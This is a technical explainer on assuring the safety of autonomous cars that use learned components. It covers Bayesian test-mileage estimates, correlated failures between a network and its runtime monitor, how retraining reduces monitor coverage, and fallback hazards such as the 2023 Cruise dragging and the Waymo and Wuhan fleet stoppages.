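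Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require a probability for every possible fatality rate. The conservative method requires only the 90% figure and assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with it. For a drive without fatalities, it assigns the 90% to a car that is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and the remaining 10% to one that is only just worse than them, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect by driving.

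The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% confidence corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The test drive therefore has to raise the odds by a factor of 19/9, or 2.1. Each mile without a fatality raises them slightly, since the good car is more likely to complete it. The required distance is

miles = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million.

An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has to raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles of driving, while one who starts with 95% confidence needs none. The method keeps the assessor from adding unjustified assumptions about the other possible rates, but it cannot show that the starting confidence is justified.

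Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple, verifiable safety channels that use no machine learning. A proof that the monitor's code is correct would be part of the evidence, but the 90% refers to fatalities from the whole car, so the maker also needs evidence about the sensors and the fallback. If the monitor is a trained network, conventional verification provides much less support for such a high figure.

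The result also applies only to the tested car in the tested conditions. If the car has driven 69 million miles in one city, an assessor who is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car needs about 19 million more miles of driving there. An assessor who is 80% confident needs 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

### Separate estimates for separate conditions

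A single figure can hide large differences between conditions. *CUBICS* divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. The researchers tested the method on an object detector, using driving images from the public BDD100K data set. These are some of the results for people:

| Conditions | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
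|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

Each estimate adds one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to the counts, which keeps a tiny sample from producing an extreme result. For example, the detector missed the only truck it encountered in fog at night, so its estimated detection rate there is 0.33 instead of zero. When the car cannot identify the conditions with certainty, the method divides each observation among the possible conditions. An observation that is 80% likely to come from rain counts as 0.8 of an observation for rain.

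The estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is very uncertain. Even if the 22 people were independent observations, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and people in the same image are not independent. The maker can still use the low figure to decide where to collect more data, or which conditions to exclude until it has that data.

Separate estimates also let the maker adjust for a different city. About 0.1% of the people in these images appear in fog at dawn or dusk, so those conditions hardly affect the overall detection rate. If 10% did, the rate would fall from 0.65 to about 0.61.

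A maker could apply the same method to a monitor by counting, for each situation, the network errors that the monitor catches, but would soon run short of data. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and showing a coverage of even 0.90 in every one would take about 30,000 hazardous situations in total, without a miss. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, and it cannot account for conditions that nobody listed. If the car mistakes fog for clear weather or the reverse, the evidence is counted under the wrong condition. In the researchers' tests, adding clear-day results to the foggy ones made the detector look better in fog than it was.

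### What the operating records must contain

A fleet's records can support a coverage figure only if they distinguish the monitor's false alarms from the dangers it missed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers, so 99.992% of its decisions are correct. But if only 20 of those decisions called for an intervention, its coverage is at most 0.90.

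Many records show that the monitor failed but not the type of failure. Omitting the type does no harm while there are no failures, but after a single failure it can make a calculation meant to be cautious far too optimistic. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who took the type of failure into account needed about 10 trillion more to regain the original confidence. The calculation gave a figure about 1,000 times smaller for an assessor who ignored the type.

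The difference arises because a cautious assessor has to consider that a good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of mistake, so that observing that mistake would be strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed, and not how, lacks this evidence. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can then stay cautious by repeating the calculation for every possible split between false alarms and missed dangers and using the lowest resulting confidence.

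The calculation also treats the monitor's decisions as independent, although many are made moments apart in the same scene. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about independence, a growing run of correct decisions at first raised the assessor's confidence but eventually lowered it. A very long run without failures may just mean the car has stayed in easy conditions.

Successful interventions are the hardest events to count. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the record does not show whether braking prevented an accident. Engineers have to use the data recorded beforehand to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, including how other road users would have reacted. A coverage figure from a fleet with an active monitor therefore depends partly on simulated accidents.

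## Does the monitor catch the failures that the learned component actually makes?

A monitor may catch far fewer of the network's failures than its general detection rate suggests, because situations where the network fails are often hard for the monitor too. The share it catches can also fall when engineers retrain the network, even if retraining improves the network. In one simulation, a monitored car crashed more often with a controller that was safer on its own.

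### Situations that are hard for both

If two parts fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same situation is the product of their failure probabilities. The general formula has another term:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance.

Here p_A and p_B are the two failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if the parts fail together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often.

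Suppose 90% of the city car's encounters with pedestrians happen in easy conditions, where the camera network and the lidar monitor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. The other 10% happen in hard conditions, such as heavy rain at night, where each misses one in ten. Within each set of conditions, the camera network's misses are independent of the lidar monitor's.

Overall, each part misses 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1% of pedestrians. The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010, about eight times the 0.00012 obtained by multiplying the two overall rates. The difference, about 0.0009, is the covariance. Nearly all the joint misses happen in the hard conditions.

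The monitor in this example detects 98.9% of all pedestrians but only 90.8% of those the network misses. Using the 98.9% figure in a safety case would give a 92-fold risk reduction, but the actual reduction is 11-fold. This can happen even if the monitor and the network share no processor, power supply or software, so a search for shared parts, such as engineers carry out for ASIL decomposition, could miss the problem.

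The covariance can also be negative, which helps the maker. If the monitor's hard conditions are a different 10% of encounters from the network's, the joint miss rate drops to about 0.00002, nearly six times lower than the product. A maker should therefore choose a monitor that works well where the network is weak, even if another monitor has a better overall detection rate.

### Separately written programs

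Engineers long hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this by having 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

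The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 tests in which more than one failed. There were 1,255, about ten times as many. In two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of the tests that the second failed. If these failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once in a million tests.

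Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines each. The result means that multiple versions are less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

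A camera network and a lidar monitor differ more from each other than Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, which were all written from one specification. But one explanation they considered for the programs' shared failures, that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, could also apply to detecting pedestrians. For conventional software, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. A maker that generates several versions of its monitor this way would still have to test whether they fail on the same inputs.

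### Redundant neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured shared errors between neural networks. They used the correlation ρ, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If two parts have the same small failure probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p².

A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that about one in 100 of one part's failures coincides with a failure of the other, beyond those expected by chance. In the pedestrian example above, the correlation is only 0.08, but the two parts fail together eight times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

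The researchers trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs, and varied how much the two networks in a pair had in common. These are some of the correlations between their errors:

| What the two networks shared | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, design and method of setting initial weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Training data only | 0.71 | 0.74 |
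| Design and method of setting initial weights | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Using separate training data reduced the correlation, but changing the design made almost no difference. The errors overlapped most where the networks were confident. For the half of the letters on which the pair was most confident, the correlation was at least 0.98 even when the networks shared none of the three. A monitor that compares two such networks would therefore give little warning of a confident mistake, unless the networks happened to give different wrong answers.

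Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising networks during training for making the same errors. A mild penalty raised the accuracy of a pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from over 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. As a simple stand-in for different sensors, each of five networks received a view of three-dimensional digits from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.24. All five were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected from their individual error rates if the errors were independent.

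The researchers call these results preliminary and note that they do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. The tasks were far simpler than driving, and the networks made errors much more often than a car's safety target would allow. The correlations cannot be applied to cars, but they show that separate designs and training data do not guarantee independent errors.

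### The cost of proving independence

Independence could bring very large savings. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images a maker would need in order to show directly that its perception system causes few enough deaths. The table uses their most favourable assumptions, including a labelling cost of €0.775 per image.

| Perception | Labelled images | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
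| One system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two systems with independent errors | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two systems with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

With a correlation of 0.01, two systems still need about 40 times fewer images than one system, but about 700 times more than if their errors were independent. Showing that the correlation is low enough takes data too. In the earlier example for ISO 21448, the camera and lidar channels could both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million encounters, and each channel could miss one in 1,000. For this to work, the correlation must be no higher than about 0.001. By the formula in the study, showing this with 95% confidence takes about

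1.645² / 0.000001 ≈ 2.7 million encounters,

even if the true correlation is zero. At one encounter per 100 km, that is 270 million km of driving, almost as much as the 300 million km needed to test the whole car directly. The 370,000 km in the earlier example is enough to test each channel, but not to test the assumption that allows the maker to multiply the results.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates must be extremely low, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it either. The argument from a possibly perfect monitor avoids this assumption, but only for a monitor simple enough to be free of design faults.

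### Mobileye's two perception systems

Mobileye relies on physical differences between sensors. It has developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete world model, and the company has tested each in a separate fleet. On its safety methodology page, Mobileye describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two systems' probabilities of missing it. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, this reduces the validation data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

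The company's original argument was more careful, because it allowed for some dependence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed only that

P(both fail) ≤ c × p_A × p_B,

where c is a constant. In the pedestrian example at the start of this section, c is about 8. They considered three systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each misses a danger with probability p, the majority misses it with a probability of at most 3 × c × p². For a target of one dangerous error per billion hours, they calculated that testing each system separately would take on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

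A constant c weakens this argument only slightly. Because p is squared, a c of 8 makes the required testing only about three times longer. But c is roughly 1 + ρ/p, so it grows if the systems improve while the correlation ρ between their errors stays the same. With a correlation of 0.01 and one failure per 30,000 hours in each system, c is about 300.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave physical reasons for expecting little dependence between different sensors' errors. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expected the errors to differ: a camera might miss a real object, while lidar might report a nonexistent one. That difference is plausible in light snow, but lidar can also miss objects in bad weather. By the rule of thumb in *Perception Simplex*,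 haze cuts lidar's range to a tenth.

*Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes a simpler comparison from Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive. He imagines carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asks how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works well for software crashes, but a shared physical cause, such as falling into water, may make both phones fail.

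*Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, an Ars Technica article on MacSurfer, criticised Mobileye's calculation, which multiplies the error rates of two systems. If each makes a serious error once per 30,000 hours, the result is one joint error per 900 million hours. Philip Koopman, the UL 4600 contributor, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly, but he doubted that the sensors would be as independent as the company assumed and wanted evidence from practice. Another analyst, Sam Abuelsamid, pointed out that the software combining the two systems can add errors of its own.

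With a correlation of 0.01, the two systems would fail together about once per 3 million hours. That is 300 times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates, but still 100 times lower than the rate for either system alone. Separate systems can be very valuable even if the claimed credit is much too high. The multiplication is conservative in one respect, because it counts any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, although each may last only seconds.

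To benefit whenever either of two complete world models detects a danger, the car has to react to objects that only one of them reports, including false ones. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that different perception systems often disagree about things that don't matter, and that in some designs each disagreement can stop the car. It also states that a second world model reveals a functional insufficiency in the first only if it does not have the same one at that moment.

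### A safer controller with a less effective monitor

So far we have considered a learned component that stays the same, but manufacturers keep retraining theirs. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested how retraining affects an unchanged monitor, using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, saved at five stages of training.

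The monitor contained no machine learning and used a lidar that the controller did not. It compared successive scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking if the car could otherwise hit one.

Each version of the controller drove 150 routes at four traffic levels, with four random variations of each combination, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. It first drove each scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same drive with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor therefore faced exactly the crashes the controller had caused.

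The second, third and fourth columns are for default traffic, and the last is an average over all four traffic levels.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Crashes per km with monitor, all traffic levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.206 |
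| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42% in default traffic, but the monitor's coverage dropped from 0.76 to 0.57. These changes roughly cancelled out, and the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.120 to 0.125 per km, a difference that could be due to chance.

Averaged over all traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose by 13%, from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. A maker that measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still applied at stage 5 would have predicted a rate of 0.107 per km, and the actual rate was more than 60% higher.

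In the same averages, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.45 to 0.24 per km, while crashes that it could not prevent rose from 0.15 to 0.17. Training had mostly removed situations that the monitor handled well, and had made some of the others more frequent. Both changes lower coverage, but only the second makes the whole car less safe.

The monitor still prevented more than half of the crashes at every stage, and the car with the monitor crashed less at stage 5 than at stage 1.

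The researchers stress that the car was immature. In default traffic without the monitor, even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 km, and a real car's rarer failures may follow a different pattern. They also studied only one course of training, so another might have produced a different trend.

The monitor could not cause crashes either, because the experiment recorded its false alarms but did not make the car brake for them. The monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's time steps. At ten steps per second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although many probably came in clusters. A car that braked hard for all of them would be unusable. A practical monitor would have to be less sensitive, which would probably lower its coverage.

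Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Nobody appears to have published a replication with a more mature car. Until someone does, we can't assume that the effect is either rare or common in practice.

### After a software update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that makers need to assess the learned component and the monitor together every time the learned component changes. This conflicts with one advantage Mobileye claims for its separate systems, that it can validate updates to each on a much smaller data set.

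Suppose the camera system misses 100 objects over a certain distance, and the radar-lidar system misses one of the same objects. Retraining eliminates 90 of the camera system's misses, but not the shared one. Testing the camera system alone would correctly show that it now misses a tenth as many objects. Multiplying the two systems' miss rates would then predict a tenth as many joint misses, but both systems would still miss that one object.

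Some ways of collecting training data make this more likely. A maker might upload the scenes that triggered the monitor's alarm, label them and use them to retrain the network. This removes the failures that the monitor catches and leaves the ones it misses. In the car park test of *Connected Dependability Cage*, for example, the monitor had nothing left to catch in the scene it had flagged once the network was retrained. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on a monitor's alarms would make the fall in coverage worse.

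Coverage can fall after an update even though the car is at least as safe as before. For example, if retraining eliminated every failure that the monitor could catch and created no new failures, coverage would drop to zero. It would be a mistake, however, to multiply the new network's lower failure rate by the share of failures that the monitor missed with the old network.

To update the coverage figure, the maker needs examples of the new network's failures. It can run the network on stored recordings, collect the scenes in which the network misses a pedestrian, and replay them through the monitor. The monitor must catch all of 30 such misses to support a coverage of 0.90. At one miss per 10,000 km, finding 30 takes about 300,000 km of recordings. If the new network misses pedestrians a tenth as often, it takes about 3 million km.

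Stored recordings work for a perception network because its output does not affect what the cameras recorded. They are much less useful for a network that steers the car, as in the CARLA experiment. A new version would drive differently and get into situations that the old recordings do not contain, so the maker needs new drives or simulations.

Until it has that evidence, a cautious maker could keep claiming the old accident rate and take no credit for the improved network. Even then, it would need evidence that the update has not made any kind of hazardous situation more frequent, especially the kinds the monitor handles badly.

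Changes to the vehicle can also make a monitor's figures out of date. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) studied a safety shield, a monitor that overrides a learned controller's unsafe actions. When the simulated vehicle became heavier or its brakes weaker, the old shield allowed collisions. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions in all tested conditions, although the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Engineers could calculate the new braking distance from known properties of the vehicle, but they have no comparable formula for predicting which pedestrians a retrained network will miss.

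## Is the fallback itself safe?

A fallback is safe only in some situations, and the monitor may trigger it in one where the fallback is dangerous. Braking to a stop protects a pedestrian ahead but can endanger people in the car behind. Pulling over clears the lane but requires working perception. In 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road.

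### Kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takeover | An attentive person and several seconds | The person is looking away |
| Stop in lane | Brakes | Traffic from behind hits the car, or it blocks a tunnel |
| Pull over | A view to the side and rear, and the car's exact position | The car hits something it has not detected |
| Degraded driving, such as lower speed | Enough working sensors | The remaining sensors have the same weakness |
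| Remote help | A data link and a free operator | The link fails, or too many cars need help at once |

If the driver has ten seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in that time, and the system that raised the alarm usually has to keep driving.

When there is no driver to take over, the usual goal is a minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. Even a car stopped on a motorway can meet this definition. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the risk need not be minimal, and that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, disclaims any safety scope.

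Pulling over often gets the vehicle to a better place to stop, but it may depend on the perception that has just failed. Suppose stopping in the lane causes an accident 1 time in 200, while pulling over causes one 1 time in 1,000 if perception works and 1 time in 20 if it has failed. Pulling over every time is then safer than stopping in the lane only if perception failures cause fewer than about 8% of alarms. For a monitor meant to catch perception errors, that share should be much higher. A manufacturer therefore cannot take the fallback's success rate from tests in which perception is working.

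### The Cruise accident of October 2023

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), commissioned two reports on the accident, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined them into a single timeline. Times are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian walks across the robotaxi's lane. The car speeds up from 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model predicts that she will be out of the way. |
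| −2.9 | A human driver hits her in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Braking at once would have avoided her. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and wrongly registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath. |
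| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement. |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows down. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. |

The car had stopped after 1.78 seconds, but 0.05 seconds later it started moving again to reach a supposedly better state. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the three errors that Exponent found behind the decision to move. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so these errors were functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448.

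Perception was also at its weakest when the fallback began. The car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

The wheel-slip check limited the harm. It only had to detect that the car was not moving as it should, a much simpler task than recognising a person. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

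Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started to pull over. Koopman argues that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for remote help, even if it blocks the lane. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have led the company to design its cars to pull over instead.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the company described the defect as a car pulling over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

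Cruise paid for both reports, and Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. Koopman recommends reading the reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give. That makes the unfavourable details in the timeline more credible, though Exponent's report has redactions and may leave out other unfavourable details.

In a safety case, the accident belongs in the last term of the credit formula, which covers accidents that the fallback itself causes. The first impact would have counted against the network and the monitor with or without a fallback, but the dragging happened only because the car had a fallback that moved it.

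### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests delayed the answers (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The 7,000 figure leaves out the approaches that ended with a stopped car, so it is not a success rate.

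A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each car in a fleet of 500 normally asks for help once every five hours, which makes 100 requests an hour. Five operators who take one minute per request can answer 300 an hour. In a power cut, each moving car asks every 20 minutes. The operators can then keep only 100 cars moving, since those alone produce 300 requests an hour. The other 400 stand still, and each waits about 80 minutes for an answer.

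Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Stopped cars can also slow the recovery. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to free particular cars first.

Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the company then announced a software update to let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", better emergency procedures, and new training for first responders. The update should reduce the number of requests, but each car relies more on its own software to determine whether the junction is clear, so a safety case that credited the remote check would have to be revised.

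The stoppage in Wuhan, China, was more dangerous. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped (Reuters, 2026), and police blamed a "system failure". Some of the cars were on elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

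The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the failure more specifically to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were. Baidu has not confirmed the details. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not published what caused the failure or how it had fixed it.

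The known remedies are therefore mostly restrictions. Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan, and the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that permits resumed in July. In early August, Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes the reopened area as mainly suburban roads with simpler traffic.

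An average failure rate can hide this kind of event. Suppose 100 cars each drive 200 km a day, and each stops in its lane once per 10,000 km. If the stops are independent, the operator has to rescue two cars a day on average. If a shared cause instead stops all 100 cars once every 50 days, the rate is still one stop per 10,000 km, but the operator has to rescue 100 cars at once, and the stopped cars block the roads the rescuers need. A safety case that multiplies the number of stops by a fixed risk per stop gives the same result in both scenarios.

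These are dependent failures, but the shared part may be outside the cars, such as a cloud service, a mobile network, a map update or the city's power supply. A maker has to look for such causes as carefully as for a shared processor. It can then limit how many cars depend on each one, or give the cars a fallback that works without it.

### How often does a car brake for nothing?

A false-alarm rate that is tiny per check can be far too high per kilometre. A monitor that runs ten times a second in a car averaging 30 km/h makes 1,200 checks per kilometre. With one false alarm per million checks, the car brakes needlessly about once every 830 km. If it drives 200 km a day, that happens about every four days, and a fleet of 500 such cars would have 120 false stops a day. Reducing the rate to one false stop per 100,000 km would require no more than one false alarm per 120 million checks.

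In the running example, the camera network misses a pedestrian once per 10,000 km, and the monitor catches 95% of these misses. It also raises 12 false alarms over the same distance, so if the vehicle brakes at every alarm, about 93% of its interventions would be needless.

Braking only after three alarms in a row prevents fewer false stops than it would if the checks were independent, because successive images are nearly identical. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm and each false alarm has a 50% chance of persisting into the next check, the car brakes needlessly about every 7 km, compared with about once per 830,000 km if the checks were independent. Waiting for the two extra checks also delays braking by 0.2 seconds when the danger is real.

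A needless stop is more dangerous the harder the robotaxi brakes. Suppose the robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 22.6 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 4 m/s², 10.5 metres is enough. A driver following one second behind, at about 14 metres, would crash in the first case but not in the second.

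A May 2026 amendment to the UN's draft technical regulation on automated driving set the lower figure, a deceleration of 4 m/s², in an entry on fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a database of vehicle rules. But braking this gently doubles the car's own stopping distance to 24 metres, so the car would hit a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. A maker may therefore need hard braking for an imminent collision, gentle braking for general doubt about the sensors, and a monitor that can determine which one applies.

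The Wuhan stoppage provides some evidence on rear-end collisions. 凤凰网's account of the first hundred days afterward reports several crashes in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars, but gives no exact number. Even three crashes among 100 cars would be 3% per stop, thirty times the one in a thousand assumed in the earlier example. Those cars stood on main roads for a long time, so the figure would not apply to a car that brakes and drives on after two seconds. But if a fallback ends in a stop in a fast lane, the safety case should support the one-in-a-thousand rate with evidence rather than assume it.

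### Keeping a safe way out

A maker can also design normal driving so that the fallback always remains possible. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses model predictive control (MPC) for this, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

Their controller makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the network's estimate of the vehicle's position. The fallback plan may use only measurements that do not depend on the network, such as speed, and must end in a recovery set, which is a set of states where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely without the network. For a drone, one such state is being landed in a field. The Simplex switch relies on a similar region, but its simple controller normally needs the vehicle's full state.

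Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm after that action, the vehicle can still reach safety by following the rest of the previous fallback plan. If the controller can't find a pair of plans that meets these conditions, it doesn't take the risky step.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road on which it must not land. Its controller slowed down, kept a landing on the near side available, and crossed only once it had found a path that would let it land on the far side if its vision failed. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure came down on the road. In another simulation, the drone lost its vision while landing. The first controller aborted the landing and flew away, while a controller that assumed perception always worked crashed.

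The drone simulations used a perfect monitor. The researchers tested a realistic one in an aircraft simulator, where a network estimated the aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. They had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests also included rain, snow and night. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The controller could tolerate errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees.

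The monitor was an autoencoder like SMIRK's, with a threshold set by conformal prediction. Readings within one run are not independent, so the researchers calibrated it only on the first moment in each run when the network's error exceeded the tolerance. If n calibration runs contain such an error, then

probability of a missed error ≤ δ + 1 / (n + 1),

where δ is a level that the engineers choose. If operation differs from calibration, the formula has another term for the difference, which engineers usually can't measure.

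With 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs, the share of missed errors stayed within the limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero for limits as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left the runway, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary, even though the network's error may have been real.

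This result supports the fallback's success rate in the coverage formula of a credit claim. That rate is usually measured, but here it follows from a proof, as long as the alarm comes in time. The monitor's miss rate then becomes the main uncertainty, and a 10% limit on it corresponds to a coverage of 0.90.

The proof makes the demanding assumptions that engineers know how the vehicle moves and how strongly wind or other disturbances can push it, that the remaining measurements are accurate, and that a recovery set exists. A stopped aircraft counted as safe on the simulated runway because nothing else was moving there, but a car stopped on an elevated road in Wuhan was not safe in that sense. For a city car, engineers would have to define recovery sets such as parking bays and wide shoulders, and where there are none, the car would have to slow down or take another route. The method also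 doesn't yet let the vehicle return to normal driving after an alarm, so every false alarm ends the trip.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power may not put a walking robot in a safe state. Machine safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. Category 0 is usually the most dependable choice for a robot arm with brakes on its joints, but a two-legged robot collapses when it loses power.

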